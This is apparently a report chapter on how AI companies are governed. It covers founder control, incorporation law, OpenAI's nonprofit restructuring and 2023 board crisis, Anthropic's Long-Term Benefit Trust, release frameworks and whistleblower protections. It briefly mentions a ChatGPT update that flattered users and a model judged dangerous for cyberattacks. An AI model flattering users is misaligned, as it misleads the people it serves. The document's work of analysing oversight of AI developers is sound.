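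Investors seem willing to accept multiple share classes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. His figures also show that, since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

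Ritter's figures are evidence against the complaint that founders use their power to waste investors' money. They don't show that the structure causes the better returns, because the founders of the most sought-after companies are in the best position to insist on it. The figures also measure profit for shareholders, which can rise while users are harmed.

How founder control affects safety depends on the founder, because it protects those who would give up profit to prevent harm as well as those who wouldn't. In a company with scattered shareholders, there is some chance of correcting either kind of leader, usually towards the market's preferences. A controlled company keeps its leader even if his judgement gets worse with age or his views change. His values therefore matter much more, which is one reason to expect larger differences between leaders at Meta or xAI than in studies of ordinary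 listed companies.

Founder control can protect a company from its shareholders, but not from pressure from competitors or its own desire for government business. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025, even though no shareholder revolt could have forced it to. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet.

One compromise is to let the founder's extra votes expire after a fixed period, often seven years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. The founder would still have time to establish the company's habits, but would need the other shareholders' agreement to keep control for life.

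### Choosing another state's law

A company can also change the rules that apply to its directors by reincorporating in another state. American companies may incorporate in any state, wherever they do business, and that state's law governs what directors owe to shareholders. Delaware has long been the most popular choice, and fees from companies incorporated there pay for a large part of its budget.

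In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's Tesla pay package, worth about $56 billion, because she found that he had controlled the process and that shareholders had voted without proper information. The state's supreme court restored the package in December 2025. After the 2024 ruling, Musk told other companies to leave Delaware. He moved SpaceX's incorporation to Texas that February and Tesla's in June, and had already merged Twitter into a Nevada company. The travel company TripAdvisor and the games platform Roblox later moved their incorporation to Nevada, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved its to Texas.

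Delaware's legislature responded in March 2025 with a law that makes it easier for a controlling shareholder's deal with the company to survive a court challenge, as long as either independent directors or the other shareholders properly approve it. The law left the oversight duty unchanged, but it restricted the internal records that shareholders can inspect before suing, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and papers prepared for the board.

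That restriction may matter more for safety than the rules on deals. The plaintiffs in the first Boeing case built their claims from 630,000 pages of records. Under the new law, they could still have discovered that the minutes never mentioned aircraft safety, but getting internal emails would have been much harder. A board whose minutes look diligent is now harder to challenge, even if its members said something quite different in private.

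Texas and Nevada give directors even more protection. Under Nevada law, a director is generally liable for damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing breach of the law. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies require shareholders to hold as much as 3% of the shares before suing on the company's behalf. At a $1 trillion company that set the 3% maximum, shareholders would need $30 billion of stock to bring a suit like the one a few pension funds brought against Boeing's directors.

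Supporters of this competition among states for incorporations say that it produces good law, since investors would pay less for shares in companies whose directors could cheat them. Critics reply that managers and founders choose the state that suits them. Neither argument gives a state a reason to protect people outside the company. A passenger on a badly built aircraft or a teenager using a chatbot has no say in where the company incorporates, and their worries don't affect its share price.

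## Nonprofit and trust control at OpenAI and Anthropic

A founder with most of the votes can protect a company's social aims, but only while he keeps those votes. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to make their social aims last by letting someone other than the shareholders choose directors. A charity chooses the whole board of OpenAI's commercial company, and a trust chooses most of Anthropic's. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, so their directors have duties that Boeing's and Meta's do not.

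### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Such a company names a public benefit in its charter, and its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, states its benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

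The statute doesn't set how much weight directors must give each interest. As under the business judgment rule, informed directors without a conflict of interest could probably release a risky model or hold it back without breaching their duty.

Being a public benefit corporation makes more difference when someone tries to buy the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong person to run it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered what the buyer would do with the platform. That discretion removes one cause of amoral drift, though nothing obliges such a board to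 reject the offer.

Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the three interests, and in an unlisted company the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. When Anthropic listed at $83 a share in November 2026, about 24,000 shares were enough. OpenAI's staff sold shares in October 2025 at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, which made 2% worth $10 billion. Only a few large holders, such as Microsoft and OpenAI's own charity, could have brought a case.

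A user whom a model harms can't sue under this law. Directors owe no duty to a person just because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Without this restriction, almost anyone could claim an interest in a company whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity, and opponents could take nearly every decision to court. But the restriction leaves enforcement to shareholders, who profit when the company neglects its purpose. A charity that cared about AI safety could buy $2 million of Anthropic's shares and sue, which may be the only way this law offers to protect the public.

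Even a successful plaintiff might not win much. Unless the charter says otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, so the usual exemption from damages protects the directors. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the law does not require an outside audit. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

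Public benefit law therefore gives well-meaning directors permission and puts little pressure on the others. Who chooses the directors matters more.

### Altman's dismissal in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI was a charity with a profit-making subsidiary, and the charity's directors had almost complete legal control over both. The charity had no shareholders. Its directors chose their own successors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the subsidiary but had no board seat and no vote. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

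On Friday 17 November, four of the board's six members (the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders) dismissed Sam Altman and removed his ally Greg Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft's managers learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Over the weekend senior managers, including Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, pressed the directors to take Altman back. The talks failed, and late on Sunday the board gave the job to Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

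On Monday almost the entire staff signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The signatories also complained that directors had told managers that letting the company collapse "would be consistent with the mission". That could have been true, since the charity's purpose was to benefit humanity, but it was unlikely to persuade employees to stay.

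On Tuesday night, four days after the dismissal, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him as new members.

Microsoft could not outvote OpenAI's directors, but it had rights to use OpenAI's technology, supplied the computers that ran it and could afford to hire all the staff. If the staff had moved, they could have gone on building the same kind of models without a nonprofit controlling them. The board was choosing between an OpenAI led by someone it distrusted and an OpenAI with almost no staff. It had used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but that power gave it little control if the company's staff and technology could leave with him.

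The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not over concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers found that the directors had acted within their powers, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

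Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, writes that the precise dynamics remain contested. The deal that brought Altman back also created the board that commissioned the review. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. If she is right, the quarrel over trust was partly about safety, because directors need accurate information from their chief executive to know whether a model is safe.

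Still, the episode is weak evidence of how staff would react if a board held back a dangerous model, because nobody asked them to choose between Altman and a safer product. A delay would hurt employees much less than losing a popular leader and a planned sale of their shares. But a chief executive who has seen his staff defeat a board has less reason to give way to the next one.

### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

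OpenAI replaced this structure in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC. It has the sole right to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say because they supervise charities, and OpenAI was moving a charity's assets into a business. They agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions, which OpenAI accepted in a memorandum with California and which the Delaware attorney general set out in a parallel statement:

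- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can demand changes, and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the commercial company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors receive.
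- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the commercial board.
- The Delaware attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

The first condition is much stricter than Delaware's public benefit statute, which lets directors accept some danger to the public in exchange for revenue. The condition forbids this, at least when directors recognise that the question is one of safety. A breach would be hard to prove, because people who want to release a model can usually find a reason connected with the mission, such as the good the model will do or the need to stay ahead of a less careful competitor.

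The condition about separate directors addresses the overlap between the two boards. After the restructuring, they had almost the same members, including Altman, and only Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, sat on the foundation's board but not the company's. To punish the company's board for a reckless release, the foundation would have needed most of its directors to vote to punish themselves.

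Ellen Aprill, a charity law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the charity mainly handing out grants. But for directors who serve on both boards, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also said outsiders can't easily judge how well such a company governs itself, because the law requires very little public disclosure.

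In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano as a director. He and Kolter give the foundation two directors without a vote on the commercial board, the number the agreement required by late October. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends commercial board meetings as an observer. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust until 2024, when he left to work for the US government.

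His appointment gives the committee a second member who can judge technical evidence for himself. When it announced the appointment, the OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". But Christiano also advises the government's centre for testing AI models, and the appointment means he now has to stay out of all the centre's model evaluations and any of its other work that involves OpenAI.

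The committee's other members may also be able to outvote Kolter and Christiano. In late 2025 the committee had four members, and the three besides Kolter all sat on the commercial board. If those three are still members, they have a three-to-two majority.

The conditions can change too. An expert told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, arguing that its structure made it hard to list shares at a good price. "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," he added. Both attorneys general are elected, so the strength of OpenAI's promises depends partly on who wins those offices, much as X's consent order depends on who runs the FTC.

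### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The lawyers who designed it explained the idea in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees hold special shares that let them elect one of five directors at first and a majority later, as time passed and the company raised money. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted its directors to have the right incentives when their decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic.

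Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas called the arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen" and the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". A trust shifts some of the company's dependence from its chief executive's values to those of five people whom the public knows much less well.

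At its listing in November 2026 Anthropic had five classes of shares. The table combines the prospectus with details from Lichtenberg.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, founders and earlier investors | one per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | yes |
| N | business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | none, unless the law requires one | yes |
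| F | the seven co-founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of the general vote | no |
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects and removes most directors | no |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | certain limited matters | no |

The trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders fill the other three seats and decide most other shareholder questions by general vote, and the founders control every general vote through their single Class F share. Before the listing, holders of preferred shares elected one director of their own, but public shareholders now cannot fill any seat without the founders' agreement.

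Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to use the share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's, so the public could decide an election.

Founders of other technology companies usually lose their extra votes as they sell their stock, but Class F would let Anthropic's co-founders keep 50.1% of the vote after giving most of theirs away. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg, so the seven own roughly a tenth of the company. At the usual ten votes a share, they would have about 53% of the vote. They have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the shares and, without Class F, 17% of the vote. Lichtenberg reports that a co-founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in the Class F vote, although the plan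 described in Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) required at least three of the seven to keep a minimum number of shares. The founders can therefore give up most of their stake without losing control, which weakens their financial motive to rush but also makes it easier for them to ignore everyone else.

The trust can oppose the founders only if it fills its board seats. As of 7 October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Dario and Daniela Amodei and the investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For several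 months, therefore, the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to, and he would have decided any vote on which the two groups disagreed.

One of the five trustee positions was also vacant when Anthropic published its prospectus. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. None of them comes from technical research on AI safety, although Anthropic lists it among the trust's fields of expertise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Bernanke is well placed to notice that a board is ignoring a risk, but would probably need others to explain why a model is dangerous.

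Employees' Class E shares provide a check on the trust. According to Business Standard, Anthropic planned for the shares to carry tie-breaking votes on some issues. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes them as carrying votes on specified protections. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

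Some check on the trustees is reasonable, because they choose their own successors and could become careless or pursue their own cause, and shareholders could not vote them out. Earlier in 2026 Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Employees know far more about AI than most investors do, and many joined Anthropic because of its mission. But they also own ordinary shares, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against a board that had a mission to protect. Anthropic has given its staff a formal part in a dispute of that kind, so if the trust challenges a popular leader, it may have to win over the people who work for him.

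The trust's power to elect most directors also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trust was meant to keep the board independent of management, but the exemption allows a manager to help choose board candidates.

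Class F disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. The board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer can't replace the whole board in one election. The trust's share doesn't expire, so the trust will keep choosing most directors, with no founders able to outvote it in general elections. If someone without a duty to the mission ever obtained that share, directors would still have to follow the charter's rules on public benefit. The trust may therefore matter most decades from now, under trustees who haven't been chosen yet.

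### One model, two companies

Suppose each company plans to release a model on Friday. On Monday the people who oversee safety receive test results suggesting that the model could help criminals shut down a power grid. They want to wait, but the chief executive wants to go ahead.

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee can order a halt without the commercial board's permission, even if the model has passed the company's own thresholds. Its five members can meet by video, so it could send the order the same day.

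If Altman ignored the order, the foundation could replace the commercial directors, who could then dismiss him. That would take longer, would require people on both boards to act against colleagues or themselves, and might provoke another staff revolt. The attorneys general could also go to court. In an emergency, a judge can temporarily block a decision within days, but the attorneys general would first have to know about the dispute.

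The committee's biggest difficulty is finding out about problems in time. Kolter and Christiano can attend the commercial board's meetings, and Kolter receives what its directors receive, but a product launch may never come before the board. Managers decide which releases are "major" enough to bring to the committee, and its members rely largely on tests that OpenAI's own staff run or commission. If a manager told them that the troubling result came from a faulty test, they would have four days to check whether that was true.

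At Anthropic, nobody outside the board seems to have an equivalent power to halt a release. The Swiss magazine Bilanz reports in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) that the trust can stop company decisions. But according to Popular AI, the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions can be true if the trust stops a decision by replacing the people who make it.

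The trustees could first advise against the release. Anthropic says they advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, especially those involving AI's risks, but Dario Amodei could proceed anyway. The four directors chosen by the trust could then outvote the other three and instruct him to wait. Two of the four, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, so they would probably hear of the danger first. With one of the four seats empty and the old tie-breaking rule in force, Amodei could have defeated the trust's directors.

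If the directors sided with him, the trust could remove some of them and elect others. It could in principle do this quickly, but the trustees would have to agree among themselves, find people willing to join the board during a fight, and wait for the new directors to meet and vote. The trust had left one seat empty for more than four months, so it seems unlikely that all this would happen by Friday.

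The trustees might also not know about the problem. The charter entitles them to advance notice of certain actions. In the version loops describes, these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. Letting customers use a model over the internet while it stays on Anthropic's own computers would probably not count as a transfer.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
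|---|---|---|
| Body outside management | the foundation's Safety and Security Committee | the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Power over one release | can halt it directly | can act only through directors |
| Likely speed once it has the facts | hours or days | days if its directors agree, perhaps weeks if they don't |
| Guaranteed information | what the commercial directors receive, through the chair | advance notice of certain major actions |
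| Members' independence | some may also sit on the commercial board | trustees have no financial interest |
| Who could weaken it | the foundation's board, or attorneys general who accept new terms | founders and employees together |

The speeds, which are estimates, make OpenAI's arrangement look stronger in a dispute about a single model, because fewer people have to act and an agreement with public officials defines their power. Anthropic's trust has an advantage in a slower conflict over the company's direction, because its members do not have to vote themselves off a board and can replace directors one at a time, without the disruption of dismissing a chief executive. An academic paper discussed in Fortune rated Anthropic's model as the better one but concluded that the company had not resolved the tension between mission and profit.

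Some critics doubt that the trust's advantages would survive a real conflict. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the trust exists to resist people with enormous incentives, which is hard even when the rules' drafters mean well. He worried mainly that the unpublished trust agreement might contain terms that left the trust with no real power. In October 2026 loops was still asking Anthropic to publish that agreement and a separate voting agreement that might restrict which directors the trust can choose, and thought the listing might lead to both becoming public.

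Defenders can answer that almost no company has such a body. Even a slow trust prevents investors from replacing the whole board when profits disappoint, and a leader who knows that outsiders choose most of his directors may be more careful from the start. Gadinis (2026) is sympathetic to the purpose of a public benefit charter but does not think it is enough, writing in *Berkeley Law professor* that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". The release hypothetical suggests some of what is missing: a rule for who decides on a disputed release, a duty to tell the trustees about it, and a deadline for filling empty seats.

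### Who has used these powers

The trust has elected several directors, including Jay Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Narasimhan. Nobody has reported that it removed a director or made its directors block a release. There is also no public sign that the trustees demanded the training delay of November 2026, which Amodei presented as the company's own decision.

OpenAI's board used its strongest power in 2023 when it fired Sam Altman, but he returned as CEO within days. There is no public record of the Safety and Security Committee using its power to halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, would not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed one.

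This silence is hard to interpret. A committee might have forced changes in private, and managers may drop plans they expect it to object to. It is just as possible that neither body has ever seriously disagreed with a chief executive. Both companies could find out more without waiting for a dangerous model by rehearsing a disputed release in front of independent observers, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend for any veto. A rehearsal would show how quickly the trustees or the committee hear of the problem, whether they can get the test results without asking the chief executive, and whether enough of them can be reached.

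## Release rules inside AI companies and staff who object

OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trustees leave most release decisions to managers. Employees test a model, managers compare the results with the company's safety framework, and someone approves the launch. Companies write these frameworks to decide in advance how they will respond to worrying test results, so that nobody has to argue about it in the week of a launch.

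### From a test result to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) is unusually specific about who does what. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

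The steps before a release are:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would try to get round refusals. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI managers, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for slower evidence, such as laboratory studies.
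3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. They match each way the harm could happen with a safeguard and with evidence of how well it works.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more tests, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. (Since October 2025 the committee can also halt a release itself.)

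OpenAI wrote that its advisory group has no power to "filibuster" a launch by withholding advice, because the company's leaders can decide without it. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or his delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The people who tell Altman that a model is too dangerous therefore depend on him for their positions. Their advice still has some influence, because OpenAI promised to keep a record of it, and a chief executive who overrules a written warning may have to explain himself to the board or a court.

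The framework applies only to dangers of severe harm, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI finished rolling out the flattering ChatGPT update ten days after the date on this version. Flattery was not among the dangers the framework tracked, and the same revision had moved persuasion to other policies, so staff could have followed all six steps and still released the update.

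OpenAI also kept the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that the overall risk did not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the competitor.

### The first "Critical" model

Under its 2025 rules, OpenAI had to halt further development of a "Critical" model until it had specified good enough safeguards. It had not yet done so, but expected to before any model reached that level.

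In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that a model called Astra might have reached the threshold for cyberattacks. It paused work on Astra and said on 18 August that it was rewriting its safety framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It also made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model was "Critical", the company's first at that level, and set out the stronger safeguards required.

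This is good evidence that a framework can change how a company behaves. OpenAI gave up a lot by stopping valuable work because of a test result. But it was also setting the standard for a model it already had and wanted to release. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have chosen a stricter standard in 2025, when no product depended on the choice.

Changes to the framework are decided in the same way as releases, with the advisory group making a recommendation and the chief executive or his delegate deciding. A leader who finds a rule inconvenient can therefore approve a different one. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and European law and sets somewhat tighter conditions for changes. The legal department oversees changes, the board's safety committee sees the important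 ones, and the company publishes those with its reasons within 30 days. The threshold for harm is also much lower than in the first framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Publishing the reasons will make it harder for OpenAI to weaken a rule unnoticed, but won't stop it from doing so.

### Who decides at the other companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The table uses the 2025 versions of these frameworks. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did.

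| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Board or outside body | If safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | chief executive or delegate | board can reverse a decision | halts development at "Critical" |
| Anthropic | staff and outside experts, when asked | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | board and trust receive the reports; board approves rule changes | pauses training of more capable models |
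| Google DeepMind | no named body | an "appropriate governance function" | unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review rule changes | no clear promise to stop |
| Meta | managers from several disciplines | a leadership team | none described | stops, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
| xAI | no named body | unclear | none described | "may" shut the system down temporarily |

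None of the five companies gave the final decision to somebody independent of management. Anthropic came closest, with a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves training and release decisions and makes sure the policy has enough staff and money. No other company in the study had a comparable post described in detail. But the officer decides jointly with the chief executive. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them, and it is hard for one person to do both.

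Two companies loosened their rules in 2025 without explaining why. In February xAI promised that outside testers would try to break its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions, but it replaced their names with the vague phrase in the table, so employees can no longer learn from the document whom to approach with a safety concern. Google DeepMind also began to allow comparisons with competitors' risks when it justifies a release, so it can now cite a competitor's lower standards as a reason to lower its own.

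Technical uncertainty is a fair reason for some vagueness, since a company that fixes its safeguards too early may choose the wrong ones. Avoiding fines is a less respectable reason. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and a framework that says only what the company "may" do is difficult to break.

### What the scores measure

Stelling and colleagues scored each company on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), and the researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind them. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

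The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had for each criterion would score 75%. By the same method, it would score only 39% for analysing risks. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers of AI, whereas banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. The low governance scores therefore seem to result more from companies' choices than from unsolved scientific problems. The table gives some of these scores, in percent.

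| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance overall | 49 | 35 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Senior executive for risk | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Board committee for risk | 25 | 90 | 10 or less | 10 or less | 10 or less |
| Internal audit | 25 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Outside audit or review | 75 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 90 | 25 | 10 or less | 10 or less | 75 |

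These scores rate documents, so a careful company that publishes little will do badly and may score below a careless one with good writers. xAI scored 75% for its promises to whistleblowers, but it had released Grok 4 without the test results it had promised to share. The method also rewards a company for having a process, even a poor one, so a company could earn points for a danger threshold set too high to catch anything.

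Other assessors rank the companies differently. SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its ranking. That makes G42's result a little less trustworthy than the others.

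### Why a warning may not reach the person who decides

Even a well-designed rule about who decides won't help if that person doesn't know there is a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw warning signs in May 2026 but didn't understand them until an audit in July. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. An engineer may mistake something odd for a software fault, and a colleague who would recognise the danger may never see it.

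Formal reporting also removes information. At OpenAI, the advisory group reads a report on the tests, the chief executive gets the group's recommendation, and the board's committee gets what it asks for or what managers choose to bring. Each summary is shorter than the last, and doubts about the quality of a test are easy to cut. The company's published plan for safety incidents has staff judge how serious an event is and notify "appropriate internal teams", but it doesn't say how serious an event must be before the board must be told.

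An example with invented numbers shows how easily a warning can be lost on its way up. If it has to pass through four people, and each takes it seriously and passes it on 80% of the time, it reaches the top about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If staff can also use a separate channel straight to the board that works half the time, the warning is lost only when both routes fail, which happens about 30% of the time (0.59 × 0.5). It therefore gets through about 70% of the time. Raising each of the four people from 80% to 90% would help less, bringing the figure to 66%. The second channel adds nothing if the same fear blocks both routes, for instance because staff believe the chief executive will find out who complained.

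Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff could also report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and take complaints about the officer to members of the board.

### Resignations and agreements to stay silent

An employee whose warning fails can resign publicly. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, did so in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee, whose first members included Altman. The timing suggests the criticism had some effect, although OpenAI had also recently begun to train its next major model. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

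An employee who resigns attracts attention once, then loses access and influence. If the most worried people leave, fewer of the remaining staff will object to the next launch. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods, chose to stay. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

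OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused even though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' shares. Within days the company dropped the terms and released former employees from them, except where the non-disparagement promise was mutual. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and said that summer that it would not enforce them against people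 who raised safety concerns. It made this a general promise in its 2025 framework.

### What the law protects

California already protected employees who report a breach of the law, but an AI company can create a serious danger without breaking any law. SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, extends protection to some of these cases. Since January 2026, a developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to fix the problem.

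Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who files a report, and share reports with directors at least quarterly. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

The protection applies only to employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The OpenAI team that disliked the flattering chatbot would probably have met neither condition. The law does not list reports to journalists or outside researchers as protected. In the European Union, whistleblower law has also covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

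Such cases are hard to judge from outside, as an early dispute at OpenAI shows. The company dismissed three employees around the start of October 2026. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. The three say that safety staff will now be afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

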